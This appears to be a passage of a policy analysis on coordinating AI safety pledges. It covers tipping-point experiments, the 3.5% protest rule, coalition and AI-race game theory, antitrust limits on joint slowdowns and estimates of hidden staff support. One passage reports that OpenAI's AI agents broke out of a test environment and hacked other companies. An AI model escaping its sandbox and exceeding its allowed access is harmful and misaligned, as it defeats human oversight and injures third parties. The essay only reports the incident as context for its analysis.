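In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020, published in PNAS in 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler made change more costly and planted no confederates, so somebody had to volunteer to go first. At the University of California, San Diego, 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, players were paired at random and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Green then became the better-paid colour for one player after another, until everyone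 would have earned more if the whole group had switched.

Players whose colour differed from their partner's paid a penalty, which was larger when fewer people in the group had chosen their colour. The first people to switch from blue therefore paid the most. Everyone knew how preferences were changing and how fast, so ignorance of the general trend could not explain why a group failed to switch.

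The tipping point follows from two amounts. Let b be the extra reward for choosing green, p the maximum penalty for a mismatch, and q the share of others already choosing green. Green pays better in the current round when

b > p(1 − 2q), or equivalently q > 0.5 − 0.5b/p.

Choosing green becomes worthwhile once 43% of the others have switched if the reward b is a seventh of the penalty p, and once 30% have switched if b is two fifths of p. Halving the penalty has the same effect on this tipping point as doubling the reward.

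Some people will move earlier because they expect their example to speed up the change. If someone expects to bring the change forward by γ rounds, their participation threshold falls to 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p. To go first, a player must expect to bring it forward by at least six rounds when the tipping point is 43%, but only one and a half rounds when it is 30%. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from the players' behaviour how these expectations varied. Their estimates imply that about 1% of people would expect enough of a speed-up to go first when the tipping point is 43%, and 55% would when it is 30%.

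The nine versions of the experiment, with six groups each, turned out as follows.

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
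| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted that groups would change if the tipping point was below about 35% and would not change if it was higher. It was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. It also fits all ten of Centola's groups, but that is a second analysis of the same data, not a new test of the 25% figure.

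The poll is the most useful result for an organiser. With it, five out of six groups switched, compared with none in the baseline, even though it changed nobody's pay and left the tipping point at 43%. Players already knew that preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by giving them a shared reason to expect the others to switch at the same time.

When people got faster feedback about what others were doing, one group changed quickly, but in the other groups fewer people tried to start a change than in the baseline, probably because they saw at once that almost everyone was still choosing blue. A live counter on a pledge's website could discourage people in the same way while the number of signatories is small.

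When players could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high for the norm to change and raised it over time, especially when they had just lost a lot from a mismatch. So even without pressure from an employer, colleagues who dislike the disruption of a change can keep a norm going when they would be better off abandoning it.

Most of the people who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in groups where the change succeeded. They tended to be more willing to take risks and less fond of conformity than the other players. Rewarding the earliest movers produced more of them in every group, but only half the groups changed, because the reward gave no incentive to the slightly more cautious people who had to follow.

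### 3.5%: a count of campaigns against governments

The 3.5% figure describes past campaigns. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and the researcher Maria Stephan compiled a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, nearly all of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win territorial independence. Chenoweth later observed that none had failed after at least 3.5% of the national population took part in its peak event. According to an overview by the Commons Library, an archive for activists, a campaign counted as a success if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

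The peak event is normally one mass demonstration or, for an armed campaign, the largest number of fighters at one time. The count excludes sympathisers who stayed at home and people who took part only on other days. The Center for American Progress estimates that 3.5% of the United States population is about 12 million people. Chenoweth argues that when that many people are active, many more are probably sympathetic, so the rule does not mean that 3.5% support is enough.

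Campaigns can also succeed without reaching 3.5%. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that most of the mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached that share. The Harvard Kennedy School, where Chenoweth works, has described the rule the opposite way, as the observation that most successful movements tended to reach at least 3.5%.

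Some campaigns have also failed despite passing 3.5%. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed decisively, although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. The Center for American Progress reports another such failure, in Brunei in 1962. Even without these failures, the record would be weaker evidence than it seems if few campaigns had ever grown so large. If 20 had passed 3.5% and all had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level).

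A movement may also draw large crowds because it is already winning. Chenoweth now describes the 3.5% figure as a rule of thumb, and says that momentum, organisation, leadership and staying power probably matter as much as numbers and often come before them. The campaigns in the data also took place before anyone had heard of the rule. A group that uses social media to gather a crowd of the target size may lack the years of organising behind those earlier crowds. As the Commons Library notes, Chenoweth has also found that the success rates of both violent and nonviolent mass movements have fallen in recent years.

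Two replications have questioned a related claim from the same dataset, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argued that failed nonviolent campaigns are the easiest for historians to overlook. He found that adding one such campaign to the original analysis was enough, on average, to overturn the main results. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that some results had been misreported and that others did not hold up after modest changes to the statistical analysis. They concluded that the data provide no clear basis for a large nonviolent advantage, but this does not show that nonviolence backfires.

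Neither replication tests the 3.5% figure. Failed campaigns missing from the data probably affect it less, because historians are unlikely to overlook a demonstration by one person in 30. The bigger problem for a pledge organiser is that the figure comes from attempts to bring down governments. Chenoweth has warned that it may not apply to movements seeking reform, and a pledge by AI staff is even less like those attempts. The animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, which had treated the rule as what it called dogma, later reached a similar conclusion about its own work.

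### What carries over to an AI pledge

Centola's players lost nothing by switching names once enough others had switched, but an engineer who promises to stop working on a training run may lose pay or a career even if hundreds of colleagues do the same. That risk raises the tipping point, and the formula from the colour experiment gives a rough idea of how much.

Suppose a researcher gains 1 from joining a pledge and loses 4 from being completely out of step with colleagues. The tipping point is then 37.5%. If the employer imposes a penalty of 2 on everyone who joins, however many they are, the net benefit of joining falls to −1 and the tipping point rises to 62.5%. With a penalty of 5 it reaches 100%, and above that joining is never worthwhile, however many others join, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. The game is much simpler than a workplace and the numbers are invented, but the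 example shows how quickly a penalty can make any fixed percentage irrelevant.

An employer who can punish only a few people at a time is less of an obstacle. The threat makes it more dangerous to be out of step, which raises p but doesn't change b, so the tipping point rises towards 50% but never passes it. In the example above, doubling p from 4 to 8 would raise the tipping point from 37.5% to about 44%. An organiser should therefore find out whether the company could carry out its threat against 300 people, since knowing this may matter more than getting the next 20 signatures.

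A few vocal sceptics in a laboratory are a much smaller problem than a manager who controls pay or promotions. If 10% of Centola's players had refused ever to give up the old name, the tipping point in a large group with 12-round memories would have risen only from 24.2% to about 25.5%.

The minorities in these studies were also far more dependable than signatories are likely to be. Researchers instructed the confederates never to give in, and Xie's committed agents were unable to give in. If half the signatories of a pledge would drop it under pressure, 50% of the group would have to sign to get a committed 25%. The extra people who sign because the wording is milder are probably the most likely to drop the pledge.

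Long experience of a norm also raises the tipping point. The game lasted a few dozen rounds, while some senior researchers have spent years in workplaces where people kept such doubts to themselves. New employees have less of that history, so a fast-growing company may be easier to change than one with a stable staff, unless recruits quickly learn their colleagues' habits.

Existing sympathy, by contrast, lowers the threshold. A committed minority of about 24% was needed to win over neutral players, but less than 10% was enough when players already preferred the new name. If most researchers in a department would rather discuss safety concerns openly, but nobody has wanted to be first, a small and persistent group might be enough. The poll result is consistent with this, as long as the answers are favourable. A poll that shows little support may confirm people's reasons for staying quiet.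 *Social norm change*, an introduction to recent research, summarises papers which found that norm-based interventions can backfire.

Who talks to whom could raise or lower the figure. Players met every member of their group at random, whereas employees mostly talk to their own teams. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the tipping point fell slightly when each person had only a few contacts, provided the links were random. Real departments are more like the divided communities in which Mistry and colleagues found change harder.

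The largest difference between the experiments and an AI safety pledge is that the experiments had no rivals. When a group switched from blue to green, nobody outside it gained. An AI company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, so even unanimous agreement among its staff may not achieve the pledge's aim.

Given these differences, the 25% figure has one modest use, which is in making it normal to raise safety concerns in meetings. That situation is fairly close to the naming game, because people meet repeatedly, want to fit in, and can easily change their behaviour once others have changed theirs. In a team of 12, three people who speak up consistently would be a sensible first target, but the same model is consistent with anything from two to five, depending on how long people's memories are and which norm they prefer.

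The failed groups also show that an organiser can learn little from a stalled count. With a minority of 21%, the new name gained a few converts and then lost them, and a player would have had no sign that one more committed person might have been enough. An organiser whose pledge has stalled would learn more by asking colleagues who haven't signed what is holding them back.

None of the three percentages is a suitable target for a pledge to withhold work. Chenoweth attributes the power of very large protests partly to the disruption they cause and partly to defections among the powerful. In a company, the disruption depends on which employees refuse to work and how soon others can replace them, so 3.5% of the staff could cause a great deal or almost none.

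## Working out how many companies must join

A company deciding whether to hold back an AI model is less likely than an employee to follow the crowd. The few frontier developers compete for the same customers, and each can estimate what a delay would cost. A company's participation threshold therefore depends mostly on payoffs, especially on whether its own decision changes what the others do.

### The smallest group worth joining

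In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma from two participants to many. He defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by all holding back than they would if nobody did, even though everyone outside the group carries on as before. Members may still resent the free riders, who benefit from the group's restraint without holding back themselves.

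Suppose there are seven laboratories (all the numbers here are invented). When one holds back, every laboratory, including that one, gains 1 from the lower risk, but the one that holds back also loses 2.5 from the delay.

| Laboratories holding back | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each of the others | Total for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 9 |
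| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6 | 27 |
| 7 | 4.5 | – | 31.5 |

Here k is 3, because if two laboratories hold back, each loses 0.5, and if three do, each gains 0.5. But whatever the others do, each laboratory loses 2.5 and gains only 1 from its own restraint, so it would rather be outside the group.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which agreements can last when no outside authority enforces them. He was writing about countries that share a natural resource, but the laboratories have the same problem. An agreement enforces itself if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Suppose that when a member leaves, the rest continue only if they still benefit. If one of three restrained laboratories leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they abandon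 the agreement too, and the one that left drops from 0.5 to 0. It therefore stays. A fourth laboratory would get 1.5 by joining and already gets 3 outside, so it doesn't join. The agreement settles at three members and achieves a total gain of 13.5 out of a possible 31.5, or 43%.

Barrett concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. If the example had 70 laboratories with the same costs and benefits, the stable number would still be three, but those three would achieve only 4% of the possible gain. The small number of frontier developers is therefore an advantage for anyone organising a company pledge.

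Companies also differ in how much their restraint matters. Suppose that restraint by either of the two leading laboratories is worth 2 to each company, and restraint by any of the other five is worth 0.6. The two leaders would gain 1.5 each by holding back together, while a group of four smaller laboratories would lose by doing the same. An organiser who looked only at the number of signatories would still prefer the group of four.

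Outsiders can also change the number required. Schelling imagined a harbour that clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If there are 100 owners and 90 of them operate only a third of the time, 30 of their ships are in use at once, which leaves just enough room for the other ten. With 120 owners, every one would have to take part. He also contrasted a lighthouse with whaling. If enough shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, each of them gains, even if others use the light for free. But if enough vessels hunt whales without limit, restraint is never worthwhile for the rest, however many practise it. A pledge to share safety research resembles the lighthouse, since the research is useful even if some companies contribute nothing. A pledge to slow down is closer to whaling, because one developer that presses on could create the danger that the others were trying to avoid.

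### Requiring everyone to join

Under a minimum participation clause, an agreement binds nobody until a stated number or set of parties has joined. If the seven laboratories require all seven, each knows that refusing brings 0 and joining brings 4.5, so none can leave the work to the others. However, if one laboratory refuses for any reason, the other six also get nothing.

Even a would-be free rider may have reason to accept such a clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, modelled countries that choose the clause before deciding whether to join, and found that they would agree to limit their own free riding in this way. In the seven-laboratory example, suppose each laboratory expects to have the same chance as the others of being a member. Its expected payoff is then 1.9 under a clause requiring three members,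 3.2 under one requiring five, and 4.5 under one requiring all seven. A laboratory confident of staying outside would prefer a clause requiring six, which would give it a payoff of 6.

*The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) tested this with 72 people in fixed groups of six, playing 20 rounds. Contributing cost a player 10 and returned an average of 4.5 to each group member, so k was 3, as it is for the laboratories. In half the groups, every contribution brought this return. In the other half, only the first three contributions did, so the group earned most when three people contributed and the other three benefited without contributing.

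In each round, players first voted on the minimum number of members and could see one another's choices. The most popular number became the rule. Players then joined or declined one at a time, knowing how many others had already done so. If enough joined, the software made every member contribute, so nobody could promise and then cheat.

| | Best if all six contribute | Best if three contribute |
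|---|---|---|
| Group adopted the best clause | 86 of 120 rounds | 59 of 120 rounds |
| Agreement formed under that clause | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Average share of maximum earnings | 87.5% | 68.7% |
| Share if nobody ever contributed | 37% | 54% |

The last row, derived from the payoffs, shows that groups captured about 80% of the available gain when everyone was needed and about a third when only three were. For comparison, McEvoy and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no such clause, where groups earned between 22% and 60.5% of the maximum.

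The three-member clause usually failed because a player blocked it. In 29 of the 31 failures, a player whose membership was decisive had voted for a clause of at least three and then refused to join. In 18 of those cases, the player had voted for exactly three. Where everyone had the same payoffs, joining would have earned that player 13.5 instead of 10, but the three outsiders would have earned 23.5 each. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Since the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, some players may also have refused so that others would take a turn. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015) reported the same pattern. Clauses worked very well when everybody had to join, but players often deliberately blocked them when only some had to.

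The experiment supports asking everyone to join, but its players had no strong reason to stay out. Real companies may have one, so it can be worth requiring slightly fewer signatories. If each of the seven laboratories has an independent 90% chance of being willing to join, all seven will be willing 48% of the time, and at least six will be willing 85% of the time. Multiplying the probability of meeting each requirement by the corresponding total in the first table gives an expected value of about 15 for a clause requiring seven signatories, 23 for six and 22 for five.

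These figures assume that willing laboratories join whenever the clause can be met. But with a clause of six, a willing laboratory may hold out, hoping to be the one that stays outside. The clause of six is still the better choice if willing laboratories meet it at least two thirds of the time. In the experiment, groups that had adopted a five-member clause met it 11 times out of 14 when everyone's contribution mattered. That is encouraging, but 14 is a small number and the players were not AI companies.

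Treaties often require both a minimum number of members and a measure of those members' importance before taking effect. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties that together accounted for at least 55% of 1990 emissions. An AI agreement could similarly require its signatories to account for a certain share of the computing power used to train frontier models. If it only counted companies, several small developers could bring it into force without the most important one.

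### What models of an AI race add

Coalition theory treats joining as a single decision, but AI companies watch and respond to each other for years. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a repeated race between two developers for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. Skipping them raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out the developer's own winnings.

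Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but gives it a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. If the prize is 1, and a faster win is worth proportionately more, two careful developers get 0.5 each on average and two careless ones get 0.375 each. A careless developer racing a careful one gets 0.75 and leaves the other with nothing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At this speed advantage, if the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers tend to skip precautions even though both would do better taking them. Below that range, both do better by skipping precautions. Above it, careful developers do well enough for others to copy them.

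Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it can be slowed down as a penalty. Over most of the range where the conflict exists, the most successful strategy is to commit, take precautions if the rival also commits, race if it doesn't, and punish a rival that commits and then cheats. With the numbers above, a developer that refuses to commit now gets 0.375 instead of 0.75, because its rival races too. Two that commit get 0.5 each, less the small cost of committing.

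The penalty is needed because developers could otherwise commit, cheat and still get the 0.75. When punishers lost a lot by punishing, some developers in the simulations kept committing and cheating. Results were similar whether rivals or an outside institution imposed the penalty. Developers that openly refused to commit were never punished, which preserved fast development where the risk was low. Han and colleagues consider this the main advantage over penalising every risky developer.

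That advantage depends on disaster harming only the developer that took the risk. If the public or other companies would also suffer, fast development may be a bad outcome even when both developers prefer it. The model also pairs identical developers from a population of 100, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) examined races in which conditions vary between participants. But *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) still listed the effect of commitments in complex networks as future work. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), criticises such models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, when several advanced AI systems might coexist, and for neglecting the society around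 the developers.

People in a similar race do respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback from unsafe development at 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to their prediction, participants chose unsafe development no less often at 90% than at 60%. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

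The opponent's last move did predict unsafe play. If a participant had just played safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 80% higher when the opponent had just played unsafe. People who were behind also took more risks than people who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. If the patterns hold for companies, the developer most likely to break the pledge is the one that is behind, and its rivals are likely to follow.

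*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that a disaster harms only the firm that takes the risk. In its model, two firms that care only about profit can advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Once the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

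For mutual pacing to be worth more to the firms than mutual racing, the yearly risk from racing has to exceed

(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum development speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If racing together raises both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the risk has to exceed 10% a year. Faster safety research lowers that figure, because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

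Even then, each firm may be tempted to race while the other waits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing together no longer is. In between, either can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A pledge can help most in this middle range, because the firms are in something like the assurance game, and credible information about a rival's plans could move both from racing to pacing. Nobody knows which range AI companies are in. They would also need to judge the risk alike, and their leaders clearly don't.

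### A pause that depends on having a lead

Anthropic used to promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

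The seven-laboratory example shows why the old promise was hard to sustain. A laboratory that holds back alone gets −1.5, while the other six each gain 1 whether or not they do anything in return. Under the new wording, Anthropic can make up for what it loses by pausing only if its lead is large enough to absorb the loss. Otherwise, every company close enough to overtake it would have to slow down too.

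In September 2026 those companies included at least OpenAI. Early that month, the best Anthropic and OpenAI models both scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's combined index. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model had reached 58. A gap that opened in three weeks could probably close as quickly, so this lead is unlikely to be big enough for a long pause. A pact between the two companies might be enough for a short pause. A longer one would also require Google to join, and then any other developer that could catch up while the others waited.

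Companies sometimes stop work alone, without first getting a promise from any rival. OpenAI paused some model training after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked other companies in July, Axios reported. In September it announced a wider pause after another incident, according to the Associated Press, and it later shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters. These pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own systems, which exposed the company to lawsuits and further break-ins. When a company faces such direct danger, holding back can be worth more than 2.5 to it, and the required number of participants is one. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a long delay for a risk shared by everyone.

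### Inviting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything.

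Anthropic could go first because hosting evaluators would disrupt its work far less than a pause would. Evaluators may slow some work and learn some secrets, but the company could keep training models. They could also provide the information that a later slowdown would need. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Evaluators inside both companies could help each respond sooner, if they report their findings quickly enough and rivals believe them.

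The commitment would therefore be useful with only two companies, since each could learn whether the other was pulling ahead, but it would not reassure either one about Google, Meta or xAI. For evaluators to support a general slowdown, every developer capable of taking the lead would need to have them, on terms similar enough for the findings to be comparable. Meta may be the hardest to recruit. Three days after the essay, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

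OpenAI pledged to match a promise Anthropic had already made, so neither pledge depended on a minimum number of signatories. The exchange also lacked the penalty that enforced commitments in Han's model. If one company restricted its evaluators' access, the other's obvious response would be to do the same, leaving both with less information.

### What the White House accord covers

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

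Five of the six develop frontier models, and Nvidia makes the chips that most of them use. The group is broader than the two companies with evaluator commitments, and it includes Meta, probably because the accord requires less. A company can hire an auditor without losing its competitive position, and the auditor would still be useful if a rival refused to hire one. Measures like these may therefore be worthwhile even if only one company adopts them.

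An agreement to slow down would need a different list of signatories. The six could probably manage a short pause among themselves, since they include the leading American developers. But other companies with enough money and chips, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would then have a reason to catch up, and the longer the pause, the more of them would have to join. If the auditors' findings were public, the accord could make such an agreement easier to reach, because companies could see whether the others had kept a modest promise before making a more demanding one. The record of the companies' 2023 and 2024 commitments gives some idea of how likely they are to keep a modest promise.

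### Chinese developers and open-weight models

In July, Axios reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared a slowdown would give the lead in AI to China, where developers were catching up by using open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of these models. No Chinese company has joined any of the three American commitments.

Whether Chinese developers have to join depends on how far behind they are and how long the others would pause. Xiaomi said in September that its latest open-weight model scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of its main Chinese open-weight competitors. The leading American model scored 58. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the most capable firm, so the leader can pause while the other races to catch up, and both then advance at the same pace. By that reasoning, a pause of a few weeks could begin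 without Chinese companies, but one long enough for them to catch up could not continue unless they joined. American companies would also lose customers while the Chinese companies caught up.

Open-weight models make the problem harder because a developer cannot take them back after release. It can promise not to train a stronger model, but people who have already downloaded the current one can keep modifying it. Each new group capable of dangerous work may also have to sign the pledge. But training a new frontier model still takes a great deal of computing power, so a pledge limited to the largest training runs would need far fewer signatories than one covering everything people do with existing models.

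Governments could reduce the number of parties. Schelling showed that the incentives in a many-sided dilemma can change when the participants form two blocs that each act as one. Suppose four of the seven laboratories are American and three are Chinese, and that each government can make its own companies hold back. If the American bloc races, the Chinese laboratories get 0.5 each by holding back and 0 by racing. If the American bloc holds back, they get 4.5 each by holding back and 4 by racing. They do better by holding back in both cases, and so do the Americans. All seven therefore hold back and get 4.5 each, although no single laboratory would have held back alone.

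With five American laboratories and two Chinese ones, this no longer works, because if the Americans hold back, the two Chinese laboratories get 5 each by racing and 4.5 by joining. A small bloc needs another reason to join, such as access to chips. The calculation leaves out military rivalry, which could make falling behind much worse than losing sales.

The two governments have started to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Neither country has promised to restrain its companies. Some experts told Nolan that a workable agreement would resemble nuclear arms control, with limits on both sides and a way to verify them.

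### The antitrust objection

American companies may also break the law if they agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A joint promise to delay new models looks much like such an agreement. It could raise profits, since companies that stop racing can spend less and keep prices higher. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics already suspect government intervention would mainly protect the established firms. A private pact would invite the same suspicion and have no public oversight.

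Good motives are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide that competition is harmful. Companies would add to their legal risk if they imposed penalties like those in Han's model on one another, because competitors who act jointly against a rival can face an antitrust claim for that alone.

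One reply is that most of what AI companies have agreed so far does not limit output. Courts normally weigh the benefits of shared safety standards against their harm to competition, and an auditor or evaluator can assess a model without fixing its price or release date. The companies would still have to make sure evaluators did not pass one company's commercial plans to another. Competitors are also largely protected when they petition the government together, so *Pacing the Frontier* carried much less legal risk than a private agreement with the same purpose.

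Another reply is that companies can hold back without agreeing to. Antitrust law lets a firm notice that its rival has slowed down and decide on its own to do the same, which is all that Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires. But the more explicit the conditions, the more the exchange resembles an agreement. A precise promise and a precise trigger make a minimum participation clause effective, but a prosecutor would look for them too. The risk also depends on the subject. If one company says "we will if you will" and another answers "then we will", the exchange is fairly safe when it concerns evaluators and much less so when it concerns release dates.

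The safest route to a joint slowdown is therefore through the government. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, provided that the attorney general finds no less anticompetitive way to achieve the purpose. Participants in these agreements have a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. State legislators called in September 2026 for the companies to negotiate among themselves, but such a call doesn't protect the companies from antitrust claims.

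## Estimating how many people privately agree

To judge whether a pledge could spread, an organiser needs to estimate how many people agree with it, including those who have said nothing. Signatures on earlier letters give a rough minimum. Surveys can get closer to the true number, but the people with the most to lose are the least likely to answer honestly, or at all.

### What the July count establishes

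Andrew Trask's tally of *Pacing the Frontier*, which thezvi reproduced, compares each company's signatures on the evening of the launch with its staff count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name. This can count a person twice if the company's name also appears in a job title or beside a comment. The copy of the launch list on GitHub has 533, 330 and 191 signatories from the three companies. Those counts would make the total 4.0%, so any double counting hardly matters.

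The headcounts are a bigger problem. LinkedIn includes people who have left a company without updating their profile and misses employees who have no profile. If a fifth of the profiles were out of date, the overall share would be 5.2%. The headcounts also include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, some of whom signed. If technical staff made up half of the 26,259 people and 85% of the signatories, about 7% of technical staff would have signed. Those proportions are guesses, but they show that 4% could easily understate support among the people who build the models.

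The total also kept rising, to 1,171 in a copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the next day and 1,224 by the time thezvi wrote about the letter. Most of the 90 late signatories probably already agreed with its content on launch day but hadn't seen it or hadn't got round to signing.

A signature is good evidence of support only for the text signed. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, signed while saying he did not know "whether or when" a deliberate slowdown might be necessary. Another signatory thought pacing might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder. The 4% is therefore close to a minimum for the share of staff who wanted the government to support work on pacing tools. The share who wanted to slow down may be lower than 4%, and either share could be higher.

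### What the anonymous entries show

The *Pacing the Frontier* launch list had 267 anonymous entries. Among Google's signatories, 35% withheld their names, compared with 24% of Anthropic's and 18% of both OpenAI's and Meta's. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic publicly backed the letter, while Google gave only a general statement about developing AI safely. Google staff may therefore have felt less sure that signing was safe. But Meta's leadership was the least sympathetic of the four, and its share of anonymous signatories was no higher than OpenAI's. Meta had only 62 signatories, 11 of them anonymous, so chance could partly explain its low share.

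A higher share of signatories were anonymous on the February letter against the Pentagon's demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, roughly half of them anonymous. Almost 400 came from Google, so the fairest comparison is with Google's 35% anonymous share in July. The gap suggests that people were more cautious about publicly telling their own bosses to refuse a government customer.

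The share of signatories who sign anonymously is a poor measure of fear, because the most frightened people do not sign at all. Even anonymous signatories have to trust the organisers, who must check where each person works. In a company with 100 sympathisers, suppose 60 sign openly, 20 sign anonymously and 20 stay silent, so a quarter of the signatories are anonymous. If a threat from management leaves nine open signatories and one anonymous one, the anonymous share falls to a tenth, although 90 people are now silent. An organiser can learn more by asking a few of the anonymous signatories why they withheld their names.

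### Asking people directly

The obvious way to count silent sympathisers is to ask everyone in an anonymous survey. Its main weakness is that those who reply may differ from those who don't. If a share r of the staff reply, s of them agree, and u of the people who did not reply would have agreed, then

true share = r × s + (1 − r) × u.

The survey measures r and s, and the organiser has to guess u.

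Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round of the largest recent survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts asked them for the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

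With 1,489 answers, the usual margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But if 20% of the people who did not reply held the same view, the true share would be 23%. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to answer.

A public event at Harvard offers an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the extinction question for the audience, whose average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in the 2023 survey. Changes to the wording and answer format, and the two years between the surveys, may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are bound to be unusual.

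The AI Impacts figures are also an unreliable guide to opinion inside the frontier companies. Staff there are probably under-represented because they now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. AI Impacts collected the answers well before the events of summer 2026.

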